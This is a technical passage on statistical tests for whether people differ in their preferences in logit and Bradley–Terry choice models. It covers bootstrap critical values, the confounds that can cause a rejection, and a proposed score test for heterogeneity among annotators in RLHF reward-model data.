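The methods so far improve the statistic but still take the critical value from a large-sample distribution. The parametric bootstrap instead simulates the distribution for the actual sample size and explanatory variables. Horowitz (1994), in *Bootstrap-Based Critical-Values for the Information Matrix Test*, introduced it for White's test. It works as follows:

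1. Fit the single-parameter model to the real data and compute the test statistic.
2. Keep each person's questions and options, and draw new choices from the fitted probabilities. In a dynamic model, simulate the later states as well.
3. Refit the model to the simulated choices.
4. Compute the statistic at the new estimate, using the same formula and the same columns as for the real data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 999.
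6. Count the simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of simulations plus one. This is the p-value.

In the simulated data everyone has the same preferences, so the null hypothesis is true by construction. Resampling real people would not achieve this, because the new samples would retain any differences in those people's preferences.

The model must be refitted to the simulated choices in every replication, because the real statistic also uses an estimate fitted to its own data. For the 200 travellers, the sum of d has a standard deviation of 6.7 with refitting and 20.9 if the analyst keeps the original estimate. The observed sum of 12.7 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 with refitting and 0.27 without it, so an analyst who didn't refit would lose the evidence that travellers differ.

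Horowitz explains that the bootstrap is usually more accurate than the chi-squared approximation because the large-sample distribution of the statistic does not depend on β. An error in the estimate of β therefore affects only the smaller corrections to that distribution. With the bootstrap, the error in the rejection rate usually shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n for a two-sided test, and like 1/n instead of 1/√n for a one-sided test. The simulations also replace the mixed chi-squared critical values that a one-sided test of several variances would otherwise need.

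The bootstrap is still an approximation, and Horowitz warns that it can perform badly when a covariance matrix is nearly singular. The analyst should therefore remove nearly redundant columns before starting. Increasing the number of simulations from 99 to 999 reduces the simulation error in a p-value of 0.05 from about 0.022 to about 0.007.

A correct rejection rate doesn't ensure high power. Horowitz points out that a statistic with a badly distorted size may have more power than its rivals once the bootstrap has corrected it, so size and power need separate checks. When Dhaene and Hoorelbeke adjusted the tests to have equal size in probit models, the expected-information version had much more power than the nR² version, which in many cases rejected the false model less often than the true one. The expected-information statistic is therefore the better one to bootstrap.

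### When the expected variance is hard to calculate

For some models, calculating the expected variance requires difficult integrals or sums over many possible histories. Dhaene and Hoorelbeke estimate this variance with the bootstrap. They simulate B datasets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and compute the vector D = Σd/√n each time. They then compute the statistic D′V_B⁻¹D, where D comes from the real data and V_B is the covariance matrix of the simulated vectors.

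Because V_B comes from a limited number of simulations, the statistic needs a larger critical value than the chi-squared one. The analyst multiplies the statistic by (B − q)/((B − 1)q), where q is the number of elements under test, and compares the result with an F distribution with q and B − q degrees of freedom. In the simulations of probit and linear models, 50 replications gave power close to that of the expected-information version, and the size was usually more accurate. But B must exceed q, so 50 replications would not be enough for a model with ten coefficients, which has 55 elements to test.

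This method gives the right variance for the sample size, but it still assumes that D is roughly normal. In a small sample, the analyst can also bootstrap the critical value, which means estimating V_B again for each simulated dataset. Dhaene and Hoorelbeke suggest that 50 inner and 99 outer replications will often suffice. That takes about 5,000 refits, which is quick for a small logit model but slow for a dynamic model that requires solving a fixed point at each trial parameter value.

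### Which version to use

The expected-information statistic with a bootstrap p-value is the best choice for a few hundred people and a handful of coefficients. For repeated choices, the cross-product statistic Z can replace it. If the expected variance is unavailable, the analyst can use Dhaene and Hoorelbeke's version, preferably also with bootstrap critical values.

With many thousands of people and few coefficients, the chi-squared approximation to the expected-information statistic should be adequate at the 5% level. The bootstrap is still worth running if the p-value is close to the threshold or the analyst wants to test at the 1% level. The only advantage of the nR² regression here is convenience, and an artificial regression is just as quick for a logit model.

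The full test is a poor choice when there are dozens of coefficients, even in a fairly large sample. The analyst should choose a few variances before looking at the results, or combine them into one statistic, and bootstrap the p-value. To test ten coefficients separately, for example, the analyst can compute a standardised statistic for each and compare the largest of the ten with the largest of the ten in each simulated dataset. This accounts for the higher probability that one of ten statistics will be large by chance, and avoids estimating the other elements of the matrix.

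## What besides heterogeneity can make the test reject?

Besides common preferences, a logit model with common parameters assumes logistic errors, a utility function that includes every relevant attribute in the right form, equally noisy choices by everyone, and independent answers. If any of these other assumptions is wrong, the test can reject even when everyone has the same preferences. As Ebrahim notes, White's test can detect omitted variables, nonlinearity and incorrect link functions as well as heterogeneity, so the analyst needs further checks to find the cause of a rejection.

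### The wrong link function

The link function turns a difference in utility into a choice probability. Logistic errors give the logit curve, and normal errors give the probit curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats the errors as annotators' personal deviations from a common reward. The Bradley–Terry model is then correct if the difference between an annotator's deviations for two answers follows a logistic distribution.

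Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models*, measured how White's test responds to other distributions. Their simulated people all have the same coefficients, and each makes one choice. A person chooses option A when

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − ε ≥ 0,

where x₁ follows a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, x₂ is standard normal, and x₃ is ½ or −½ with equal probability. They drew ε from four distributions, fitted a logit model to the three variables each time, and computed the full test in its outer-product form. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the 5% test rejected, with critical values either from the chi-squared distribution or simulated under logistic errors.

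| Distribution of ε | Critical value | 1,000 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Chi-squared | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Logistic | Simulated | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Normal | Chi-squared | 28 | 30 | 49 |
| Normal | Simulated | 20 | 28 | 56 |
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | Chi-squared | 12 | 23 | 79 |
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | Simulated | 6 | 19 | 84 |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | Chi-squared | 32 | 71 | 100 |
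| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | Simulated | 16 | 67 | 100 |

The logit model is correct only in the rows with logistic errors. With normal errors and 5,000 identical people, the test rejects it more than half the time. Size distortion can't explain this, because the critical values are simulated. Ji and colleagues point out that the test has power against normal errors because they make the logit model false. If the analyst fitted a probit model to the logistic data, the test would reject that model.

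Such rejections can come from a small misfit. Suppose everyone follows a probit model with a coefficient of 1, and x is 1 in half the questions and 2 in the other half. Then 84.1% choose A at x = 1 and 97.7% at x = 2. The best-fitting logit model has β = 1.76 and predicts 85.3% and 97.1%, so its errors are about one percentage point.

In this example, the average of H + s² is −0.007, whereas variation in β would make it positive. These normal errors would therefore not make a one-sided test for a varying slope reject, but Ji and colleagues used White's test, which is two-sided.

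A one-sided test gives no such protection against Student-t errors, because their heavy tails flatten the choice curve at large x, as variation in β does. A Student-t error is also the same as a normal error whose standard deviation varies at random, so with one choice per person, the data behind the Student-t rows could equally come from people who differ in how noisily they choose.

To check whether a wrong link function explains the rejection, one can fit both logit and probit models and see whether the test rejects both, or estimate the link from the data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the rewards inferred from preferences, and develops methods that assume only that the link never decreases. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates such a link by isotonic regression. But with one choice per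 person, a flexible link can absorb real variation in preferences, just as a flexible utility function can.

The link function matters much less when each person makes repeated choices. If two fitted probabilities are each wrong by one percentage point, the average product of their residuals changes by 0.0001, whereas differences between people produced average products of about 0.05 in the earlier population with slopes of 0 and 2.

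Schumann (2026), in *The Panel Information Matrix Test*, gives each person their own constant and tests the model's other coefficients, using both the single-choice terms and the cross-products. When the link was wrong, the 5% test typically rejected in 10% to 16% of samples with 1,000 people and at least ten choices each. Schumann says the individual constants separate errors in the model's form from lasting differences between people. But they remove only differences in the constant, so variation in the slopes can still cause a rejection.

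### Missing or wrongly shaped attributes

If the model omits an attribute or gives it the wrong functional form, the true probabilities on questions t and s differ from the fitted ones by δ_t and δ_s. This adds δ_t δ_s to the average product of a person's residuals, even if everyone has the same preferences. When a person sees similar questions, δ_t and δ_s tend to have the same sign, which makes their product positive. Lasting differences between people also make the average product positive, so the cross-product test can reject for either reason.

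For example, suppose 100 annotators with identical preferences each compare ten pairs of answers, one long and one short. Each annotator chooses the longer answer with probability 0.7 for essays and 0.3 for code. Half the annotators see only essays, and the other half only code. A model that omits the type of task estimates a common probability of 0.5, so δ is 0.2 for essays and −0.2 for code. Every within-person product has an expected value of 0.04, and the expected value of Z is about 11.

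If each annotator had received a random selection of both tasks, half the pairs of questions would have matched and half would have differed, so the products would have averaged zero. Random selection gives this protection in general. Maximum likelihood makes the average of e_t x_t zero over the whole sample, so if each question is an independent draw from the same pool, the average of δ_t x_t δ_s x_s is also zero, even with a wrong utility function.

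In existing data, the analyst can compare products of residuals within people to products between people. If the utility function is wrong, different people's residuals on questions t and s also have an average product of δ_t δ_s. Variation in preferences raises the average only when both residuals come from the same person. Subtracting the between-person average from the within-person average therefore removes the effect of the wrong utility function. In the example, both averages are 0.04 for essays, so the difference is zero.

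This comparison requires that several people answer each question, or at least similar ones, and that the questions people get be unrelated to their preferences. If annotators choose their own tasks, those who choose code may have different preferences from those who choose essays, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of tasks from those of preferences.

The analyst can also add the suspected attributes, squares or interactions to the model. Schumann simulated an omitted interaction by adding 1.5x₁x₂ to the true utility and fitting a logit model with only x₁ and x₂. One version of the test removes each person's constant by conditioning on how often that person chose A. With bootstrap critical values, this version rejected in 20% of samples of 500 people with ten choices each, and in 73% of samples of 1,000 people with fifteen. When the model was correct, it rejected about 6% of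 the time. Because the statistic combines the single-choice terms with the cross-products, we can't tell from these rates how often a test using only the cross-products would have rejected.

### People who differ only in how noisily they choose

Some people answer carefully and others hurry. They may agree about which option is better in every pair, but the hurried ones choose it less reliably. In a logit model, more noise has the same effect as smaller coefficients, so person i's parameters are

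β_i = (1 + c_i)β,

where c_i averages zero. The deviation from the mean is c_i β, and its variance matrix is V = τ²ββ′, where τ² is the variance of c_i. All the variation is in the direction of β itself. For small τ, the average product of two residuals is

τ² p_t(1 − p_t) p_s(1 − p_s) (x_t′β)(x_s′β).

The test is very sensitive to differences in how noisy people's choices are. Schumann's simulations multiplied each person's noise by a random factor, which was between 0.5 and 2.1 for about two thirds of people. The same version of the test rejected in 95% of samples of 500 people with ten choices each.

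The analyst needs at least two attributes to separate noise from tastes. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy or only in brevity. In one population, half the annotators give both attributes a weight of 2, and the other half choose at random. In another, half give accuracy a weight of 2 and ignore brevity, and the other half give brevity a weight of 2 and ignore accuracy. On each question, 69% of annotators in either population choose the better answer. The table gives the average product of two residuals from the same annotator.

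| Two questions about | Differences in noise | Differences in tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.036 | +0.036 |
| Brevity | +0.036 | +0.036 |
| Accuracy and brevity | +0.036 | −0.036 |

A test for variation in the accuracy weight that uses only the accuracy questions would reject equally often in both populations. The mixed pairs distinguish the populations, because someone who answers accuracy questions reliably also answers brevity questions reliably in the first population but not in the second.

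This suggests a test of the directions orthogonal to β:

1. Fit the common-parameter model and compute each question's fitted utility difference, x_t′β̂.
2. Choose an attribute and regress it on the fitted utility difference across all questions, without a constant and with weights p_t(1 − p_t). Keep the residual u_t from this regression.
3. Compute the cross-product statistic with u_t in place of the attribute: Q = Σ_i Σ_{t<s} e_it e_is u_it u_is.

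In the example, u is ½ for accuracy questions and −½ for brevity questions, so pairs of questions of the same type count positively and mixed pairs count negatively. If each annotator gets a random selection of questions, Q averages zero when annotators differ in noise and 0.009 per pair when they differ in tastes.

The regression makes u uncorrelated, after weighting, with the fitted utility difference. Choosing a combination of coefficients orthogonal to β would not be enough, because differences in noise could still affect the statistic when attributes are correlated. With k coefficients there are k − 1 directions to test, so a model with only one coefficient has none, because a difference in noise cannot be distinguished from a difference in taste.

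When differences in noise are large, the analyst can subtract the attribute's average among questions with about the same fitted utility difference, instead of using the regression in step 2. This also guards against a wrong link function, because the errors it causes depend only on that utility difference. The test follows from Chesher's argument and Neyman's projection, but its performance in realistic samples is still unknown.

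With one choice per person, a flexible link can absorb differences in noise, because they change the average choice probability by an amount that depends only on x′β. Differences in tastes change it by an amount that depends on x′Vx, which generally varies between questions with the same x′β, so the link generally can't fully absorb them.

The orthogonal test also misses complete reversals. Someone with c_i = −2 has parameters −β and prefers the opposite option in every pair, but this variation is also in the direction of β. The analyst should therefore test that direction separately and look for people who choose the lower-scoring option more than half the time.

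Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, provides some evidence on how raters differ. The study used ratings from 1,394 participants in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot answers rated from 0 to 100. It fitted one reward model to everyone, then estimated an offset and a slope for each rater to convert the model's scores into that rater's ratings, shrinking both towards the population average. This reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 8.58% compared with a single conversion for everyone.

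Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Adding ten points to every score a rater gives doesn't change the rater's pairwise choices, so offsets cannot explain a rejection in pairwise data.

The slopes are closer to 1 + c_i, but they also reflect tastes. A rater who cares about qualities the pooled reward model ignores will have a low slope even if they score answers consistently. Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in raters' values and less to noise in their ratings. The study therefore shows that people use a rating scale differently, but not that differences in noise would often cause a rejection in pairwise data. Only one rater had a negative slope after shrinkage, so there was little sign of complete reversals.

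### Answers that depend on one another

Schumann points out that the cross-products average zero under the null only if a person's answers are independent over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that preference data often violate.

Moods and passing thoughts can carry over from one answer to the next, as can the habits discussed in the section on sequences of decisions. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, but the product of neighbouring residuals averages 0.04 and halves with each further step between questions. With ten questions, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.014. Two equally common types who choose A with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 would produce the same average.

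Lasting differences in preferences do not fade as questions get further apart, so the analyst can compare products from pairs of questions at different distances. In this example, the average product falls to 0.001 among the 15 pairs that are at least five questions apart. A better design is to ask each person five questions on one day and five on another, and use only products between the two days. This removes any dependence that ends with the session, but it leaves only 25 of the 45 pairs, which lowers the expected value of Z by about a quarter for a given amount of lasting variation.

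In a related check, Raj fitted the offsets and slopes to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. They reduced error by 7.55%, compared with 8.58% for a random split, so most of the differences between raters persisted over the period of the data.

Fatigue that affects everyone equally makes a one-sided test slightly less likely to reject. Suppose everyone chooses the better answer with probability 0.88 in the first five questions and 0.69 in the last five. A model that ignores fatigue predicts about 0.79 throughout. The product of two residuals is positive on average if they come from the same half of the session and negative if they come from different halves, and the average over all pairs is −0.001. If some people tire sooner than others, they also differ in noise, and the orthogonal test applies. The same reasoning applies to people who become more consistent with practice.

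Some people tend to choose whichever option they see first. If A always comes first, this tendency looks like a lasting preference for A. Randomising the order separately for each question makes the resulting products average zero. The analyst can also add an attribute for being shown first and test whether its coefficient varies across people.

Comparisons that share an answer can also be dependent. In Sun and colleagues' account, an annotator has a separate deviation for each answer. Suppose three answers have equal rewards, and an annotator compares the first with each of the other two. If the deviations are independent across answers and stay the same between comparisons, the first answer wins both comparisons with probability one third and loses both with probability one third. The average product of the residuals is then 0.083, almost as large as the 0.09 in the earlier population of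 two types with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, even though these annotators share a reward function and differ only in their reactions to individual answers. The analyst can avoid this source of dependence by using only pairs of comparisons that have no answer in common.

### What the analyst can conclude

A rejection justifies concluding that the logit model with common parameters and independent answers does not describe the data. To attribute the failure to preferences, the analyst should check that the evidence remains after subtracting the between-person products, using answers from separate sessions, and testing the directions orthogonal to β. If it does, people probably differ persistently in the relative weights they give the attributes.

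Even these differences may come from knowledge rather than values. An annotator who knows a subject well may notice errors that others miss, and so seem to give accuracy more weight. Asking annotators which answer they think is more accurate, separately from which they prefer, would help to distinguish the two.

The test can also reject because of a trivial departure from the model if the sample is large enough. The probit example shows how small such a departure can be. The analyst should report an estimate of the variance alongside the p-value to show how large the variation is.

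The test can fail to reject even when people disagree, because they may disagree only about comparisons that weren't in the survey. Suppose half the annotators care only about accuracy and half only about politeness, but the more accurate answer in every pair is also more polite by the same amount. Both groups then make the same choices. Their disagreement would appear only if they compared an accurate but rude answer with an inaccurate but polite one.

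The sample may also be too small to detect heterogeneity. Suppose 200 people each answer two questions, the pooled probability of choosing A is one half, and the average product of their residuals is exactly zero. The standard error of that average is 0.018, so a one-sided 95% upper limit for the variance of the choice probability across people is about 0.029. The data cannot rule out a population in which half the people choose A with probability 0.67 and the other half with probability 0.33.

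## How could a single-reward model be tested before a mixture is fitted?

Chatbot developers usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) note in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that most RLHF systems fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Researchers have proposed replacing it with mixture models or personalised models, and a score test could help a developer decide whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

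### Pooled reward models and their alternatives

The neural network in a reward model computes a long list of numbers, called features, for each prompt and answer. The output layer then computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features, with a vector of weights w. The output layer is therefore a logit model, with w in place of β and the difference between the features of answers A and B as x.

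Sun, Xu and Wei give each person their own weights on a shared set of features, as in Chesher's alternative hypothesis. They train a transformer to infer a new person's weights from a few of that person's comparisons. They prove that the transformer mispredicts some people's choices even with unlimited comparisons, and they add response times to solve this. The problem comes from their simplified transformer, which applies a linear map to a nonlinear summary of the choices. An ordinary logit model could recover the person's weights from enough varied comparisons.

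*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits several reward functions at once, with mixing weights that depend on the prompt, and needs no annotator identifiers in the training data. A second stage adjusts the weights using a few examples that include information about what the user wants. Shen and colleagues prove that when groups disagree, a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable prediction error that grows with the disagreement. But this error comes from making the same prediction for every group, so a mixture avoids it only if it has information about which group a comparison came from.

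In two of the three datasets in that study, labels can also conflict when all the annotators agree. Shen and colleagues built the comparisons in these datasets from ratings of separate attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, and then pooled them. The same pair of answers can therefore have opposite labels because one is more coherent and the other more concise.

Other models let people differ in how strongly or consistently they choose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a method by Imai and colleagues that averages choice probabilities over a fitted distribution of sensitivities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies the reward by a scale that depends on information about the annotator. This model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when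 the scale is always 1.

Dividing annotators into groups does not necessarily improve predictions much. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, studied 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled reward model identified the preferred summary in 52.1% of test comparisons, and separate models for two groups of workers did so in 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the small gain may be due as much to weak reward models as to similar preferences among the workers.

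### What pooling costs in a simulation

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used simulated annotators to measure the loss from pooling. They took prompts and pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and replaced the human choices with those of three types of user. One type preferred long texts, one short, and one medium-length.

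They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, in two ways, by ordinary reward learning and by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still implies a reward for each answer, based on how much training has changed the answer's probability.

In the pooled version of the data, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. In the other version, Shirali and colleagues drew choices from all three types until they agreed, and used that choice as the label. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each fitted model ranked in the same order as the average of the three types' rewards.

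| Method | Types ignored | Types taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| DPO | 67.4 | 71.7 |

Allowing for types raised agreement by 4.3 percentage points with both methods. Some of this gain may come from less noisy labels. When the three types agree, the log-odds of their shared choice are three times the average difference in reward, so the agreed labels are less noisy than single choices. The experiment did not compare the agreed labels with pooled labels that were equally noisy.

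Pooling also makes the ranking depend on which answers the annotators compared. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, pooled DPO ranks each answer by how often it would beat a randomly sampled alternative. They estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and used them to calculate win rates. Changing how often each option appeared as the alternative could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

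They propose reducing this distortion with a correction to DPO based on the second-order expansion from the first section, in which the average choice probability depends on the variance of the reward difference across people. They prove that no M-estimator, meaning an estimator that minimises an average loss, can consistently recover this variance from anonymous data, but that pairs of choices by the same person are enough. The variance of the choice probability across people, divided by Λ′ squared, approximates the variance of the reward difference. This gives 0.09/0.0625 = 1.44 for the earlier population where half choose A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, compared with a true value of 1.92.

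The correction and the cross-product test both use the correlation between one person's choices. But Shirali and colleagues use that correlation to improve the fit, without first testing whether the variance is zero.

### A proposed test

Nobody appears to have published a score test or an information-matrix test of a reward model. The procedure proposed below combines the methods of the earlier sections, and its performance on real reward models is unknown.

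1. Group the comparisons by annotator, and divide the annotators into a training group and a test group. Train the reward model on the training group.
2. Freeze the network's features. Using only the training group, choose a few directions u, which are combinations of features that people might value differently.
3. Refit the output layer to the test group's comparisons. For each comparison, compute the fitted probability p and the residual e = y − p.
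4. Project out the output layer's score. Let S be the sum of ex over all the test comparisons and J the sum of p(1 − p)xx′. Subtract p(1 − p)x′J⁻¹S from each residual.
5. For each comparison, compute c = x′u, the difference between the two answers along the direction. Add up ec over each annotator's comparisons, square the total, subtract the sum of e²c², and halve the result.
6. Add these contributions over annotators to obtain Q. Divide Q by its standard deviation under the null to obtain Z.
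7. Obtain a one-sided p-value by parametric bootstrap, repeating steps 3 to 6 on choices simulated from the refitted model. With several directions, use the largest Z.

Step 5 gives the sum of an annotator's cross-products. Many datasets record which answer the annotator chose and which they rejected, but not which came first. The missing order doesn't affect the statistic, because swapping A and B reverses the signs of both e and c.

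The analyst can choose directions that correspond to known attributes, such as length or formality. If the features do not capture an attribute well, the analyst can add it to the output layer as an extra feature. The analyst can also search the training group for the direction with the largest cross-products. To avoid detecting differences in noise, the analyst can make each direction uncorrelated with the fitted reward difference, as the previous section describes.

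### A small numerical case

Suppose the direction is length, and an annotator makes four comparisons. In the table, c is how much longer answer A is than answer B, in standard deviations.

| Fitted probability of A | Choice | Residual e | c | ec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | B | −0.7 | −1 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | B | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The last column sums to 1.7, and the square of that sum is 2.89. The squares of the entries sum to 1.81. The annotator's contribution is half the difference, (2.89 − 1.81)/2 = 0.54. It is positive because this annotator chose the longer answer in three of the four comparisons, more often than the model predicts.

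The contribution has a variance of 0.848 under the null, by the earlier variance formula for cross-products with c in place of x. Its standard deviation is 0.92, so one annotator provides very little evidence.

Suppose 150 annotators answer questions with these fitted probabilities and differences in length, and their contributions average 0.15. Then Q = 22.5, its variance is 150 × 0.848 = 127, and Z = 22.5/√127 = 2.0. If 27 of 999 bootstrap samples give a Z at least this large, the p-value is (27 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.028, and the test rejects at the 5% level.

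The same numbers can be used to estimate how much annotators differ. If the weight on length has a small variance v across annotators, the expected value of Q is v times Q's variance under the null. The estimate of v is therefore 22.5/127 = 0.18, with a standard error of about 1/√127 = 0.09. The estimated standard deviation of the weight is the square root of v, or 0.42. When the average annotator is indifferent between two answers that differ in length by one unit, an annotator whose weight is one standard deviation above average would choose the longer answer 60% of the time.

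### Too many features

Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features, so the full information-matrix test would have 4,096 × 4,097/2 = 8,390,656 distinct elements. Their covariance matrix would contain about 35 trillion distinct entries. Testing five directions requires only five variances, or 15 elements if the analyst also tests the covariances.

The analyst chooses the directions on separate data, so searching through thousands of them does not raise the test's false-alarm rate (its size). A poor choice of directions only lowers its power.

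Refitting the output layer is also difficult with so many features. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear model with d features can perfectly fit 2d random binary answers half the time, if the features are in general position. With 4,096 features, 2d is 8,192 answers. When a perfect fit exists, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate.

This would be a problem in Raj's study of the PRISM chatbot ratings. Raj trained a reward model on comparisons from 1,113 participants and held out 5,402 comparisons from another 278. The underlying language model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 3,584 features, enough to fit 5,402 random answers perfectly almost every time.

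One solution is to replace the features with the original reward and, say, 50 principal components, the combinations that capture the most variation in the features. The analyst should compute these from the training group. The output layer then has about 100 comparisons per weight, which makes it easy to refit. The components may miss something that all annotators care about, which would make the cross-products positive even without heterogeneity. Subtracting the products between different annotators, as in the previous section, guards against this if several people answer the same or similar questions.

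### Penalties, early stopping and memorised answers

Developers often penalize large rewards or weights, or stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum, so the score is generally not zero at the fitted weights. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study a penalty on squared rewards and prove that each answer's observed average win rate differs from its fitted win rate in proportion to its reward, so the highest-reward answers win more often than the model predicts and the lowest-reward answers win less often.

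This can make the test reject when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose 500 annotators each make 20 comparisons in which A is better by one unit. They all choose A with probability 0.70, but a penalised model predicts 0.65. The average residual is 0.05, so the average product of two residuals is 0.0025. With 95,000 within-person pairs, the expected value of Z is about 3.4. In this example, step 4 subtracts 0.05 from every residual, which removes the false signal. If the analyst refits the output layer without a penalty, S is zero and step 4 changes nothing.

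Residuals from the network's own training data cause the opposite problem. Suppose annotators choose at random, and the network has memorised their answers well enough to give a 90% probability to every choice they made. The residuals are then ±0.1 instead of ±0.5, so their products fall from 0.25 to 0.01 in magnitude. The standard deviation computed from the fitted probabilities falls only from 0.25 to 0.09. Z is then a ninth of the size it should be, so the test could miss large differences between people.

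The bootstrap in step 7 does not correct this because it refits only the output layer, so it doesn't reproduce the memorisation. Retraining the whole network hundreds of times would usually take too much computation. Testing on new annotators avoids the problem. Refitting 50 weights to 5,402 comparisons still makes the squared residuals about 1% too small, but the bootstrap accounts for this because it repeats the refitting.

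If annotators write their own prompts, as PRISM participants did, the features may also absorb some of the differences between them. For example, if people who ask about programming prefer short answers, the reward model can learn to favour short answers to programming questions. The test would then detect only the differences that remain between people who ask similar questions.

### Which datasets identify the annotators?

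The test requires data that show which comparisons came from the same person. A pseudonymous code is enough, but many public datasets do not include one.

| Dataset | Contents | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 participants in Raj's version | Participants |
| Reddit TL;DR | About 179,000 comparisons of summaries | Workers |
| PluriHarms | Ratings of how harmful something is | Raters |
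| OASST2 | Conversations with ratings | Raj grouped these by author |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings of answers on several attributes | Raj grouped these by prompt |
| HH-RLHF | Chosen and rejected answers | None |

PRISM and Reddit TL;DR are the best candidates for this test. In PRISM, several comparisons can come from ratings of answers to the same prompt, so the analyst should multiply two residuals together only if they come from different prompts. Otherwise a reaction to one unusual answer could look like a lasting preference.

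The two datasets would give very different tests. Raj's held-out group has 278 participants with about 19 comparisons each. Shashidhar and colleagues report that 40 workers contributed to both the training and test portions of Reddit TL;DR. Those workers made about 71,500 comparisons in the test portion, or nearly 1,800 each. An analyst could train the network on the training portion and test the same workers on the test portion.

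The following table gives the approximate smallest standard deviation in a weight that a one-sided 5% test would detect with 80% power. These figures apply when p(1 − p) is 0.2, the answers in every pair differ by one unit along the direction, and each person's choices are otherwise independent. The last column shows how often someone one standard deviation above the average would choose the answer with more of the attribute if the average person were indifferent.

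| Test data | Annotators | Comparisons each | Smallest detectable standard deviation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, held-out group | 278 | 19 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Reddit TL;DR, test portion | 40 | 1,790 | 0.05 | 51% |

With almost 1,800 comparisons per worker, the test would detect differences too small to matter. But 40 workers are too few to represent a large population of users. The distribution of Z is also skewed with so few workers, and its 5% critical value is about 1.76 instead of 1.645. The bootstrap accounts for this skewness.

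### Why detecting variation is easier than identifying types

The original proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of annotators' preferences does not cover all pairwise data, so it does not show that testing such data for heterogeneity is pointless. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states the result more broadly and says that identification requires rankings of at least three answers.

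*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the distribution of users' reward weights β is not identifiable, even with infinitely many users, if each user makes only one binary choice. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that choices follow a logit model. The proof uses a population in which half the users have weights β and half have −β. Single choices from this population look like coin tosses, as in the earlier example with slopes of 2 and −2.

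Chidambaram and colleagues also state the conclusion for any finite number of comparisons per user, but their example fails if each user makes two, because a user's two choices are correlated. Their EM algorithm for finding types also relies on repeated choices, and multiplies together the probabilities of all of an annotator's choices.

One choice per user can be enough to detect differences in users' preferences if users choose among three answers. This follows from a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. The result requires enough variation in the answers offered and relies on the linear logit model, whereas repeated choices provide direct evidence that the same people keep choosing in the same way.

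*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about anonymous choices without assuming a logit model. If half of all annotators choose A on a question, the variance across people in the probability of choosing A could be anything from 0 to 0.25. If the same annotators answer the question twice, their answers reveal the variance. In the 0.8/0.2 population, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, but an annotator gives two different answers only 32% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points is twice the variance of 0.09.

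However, annotators may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The proposed test avoids this by using different questions, but it has to rely on the reward model's features to relate them to each other.

Even when repeated choices reveal variation, they may not reveal the types. In the 0.8/0.2 population, the probability of choosing A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09 across people. The mean and variance are the same in a population where 18% of annotators always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 64% choose at random.

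| Answers per annotator | Outcome | Two types (0.8 and 0.2) | Three types (1, 0.5 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both the same | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | All the same | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | All the same | 41% | 44% |
| 4 | Three the same, one different | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | Two of each | 15% | 24% |

The two populations produce identical data until each person has given four answers. The score test needs only two answers per person, since it requires the variance along a chosen direction but not the number or nature of the types.

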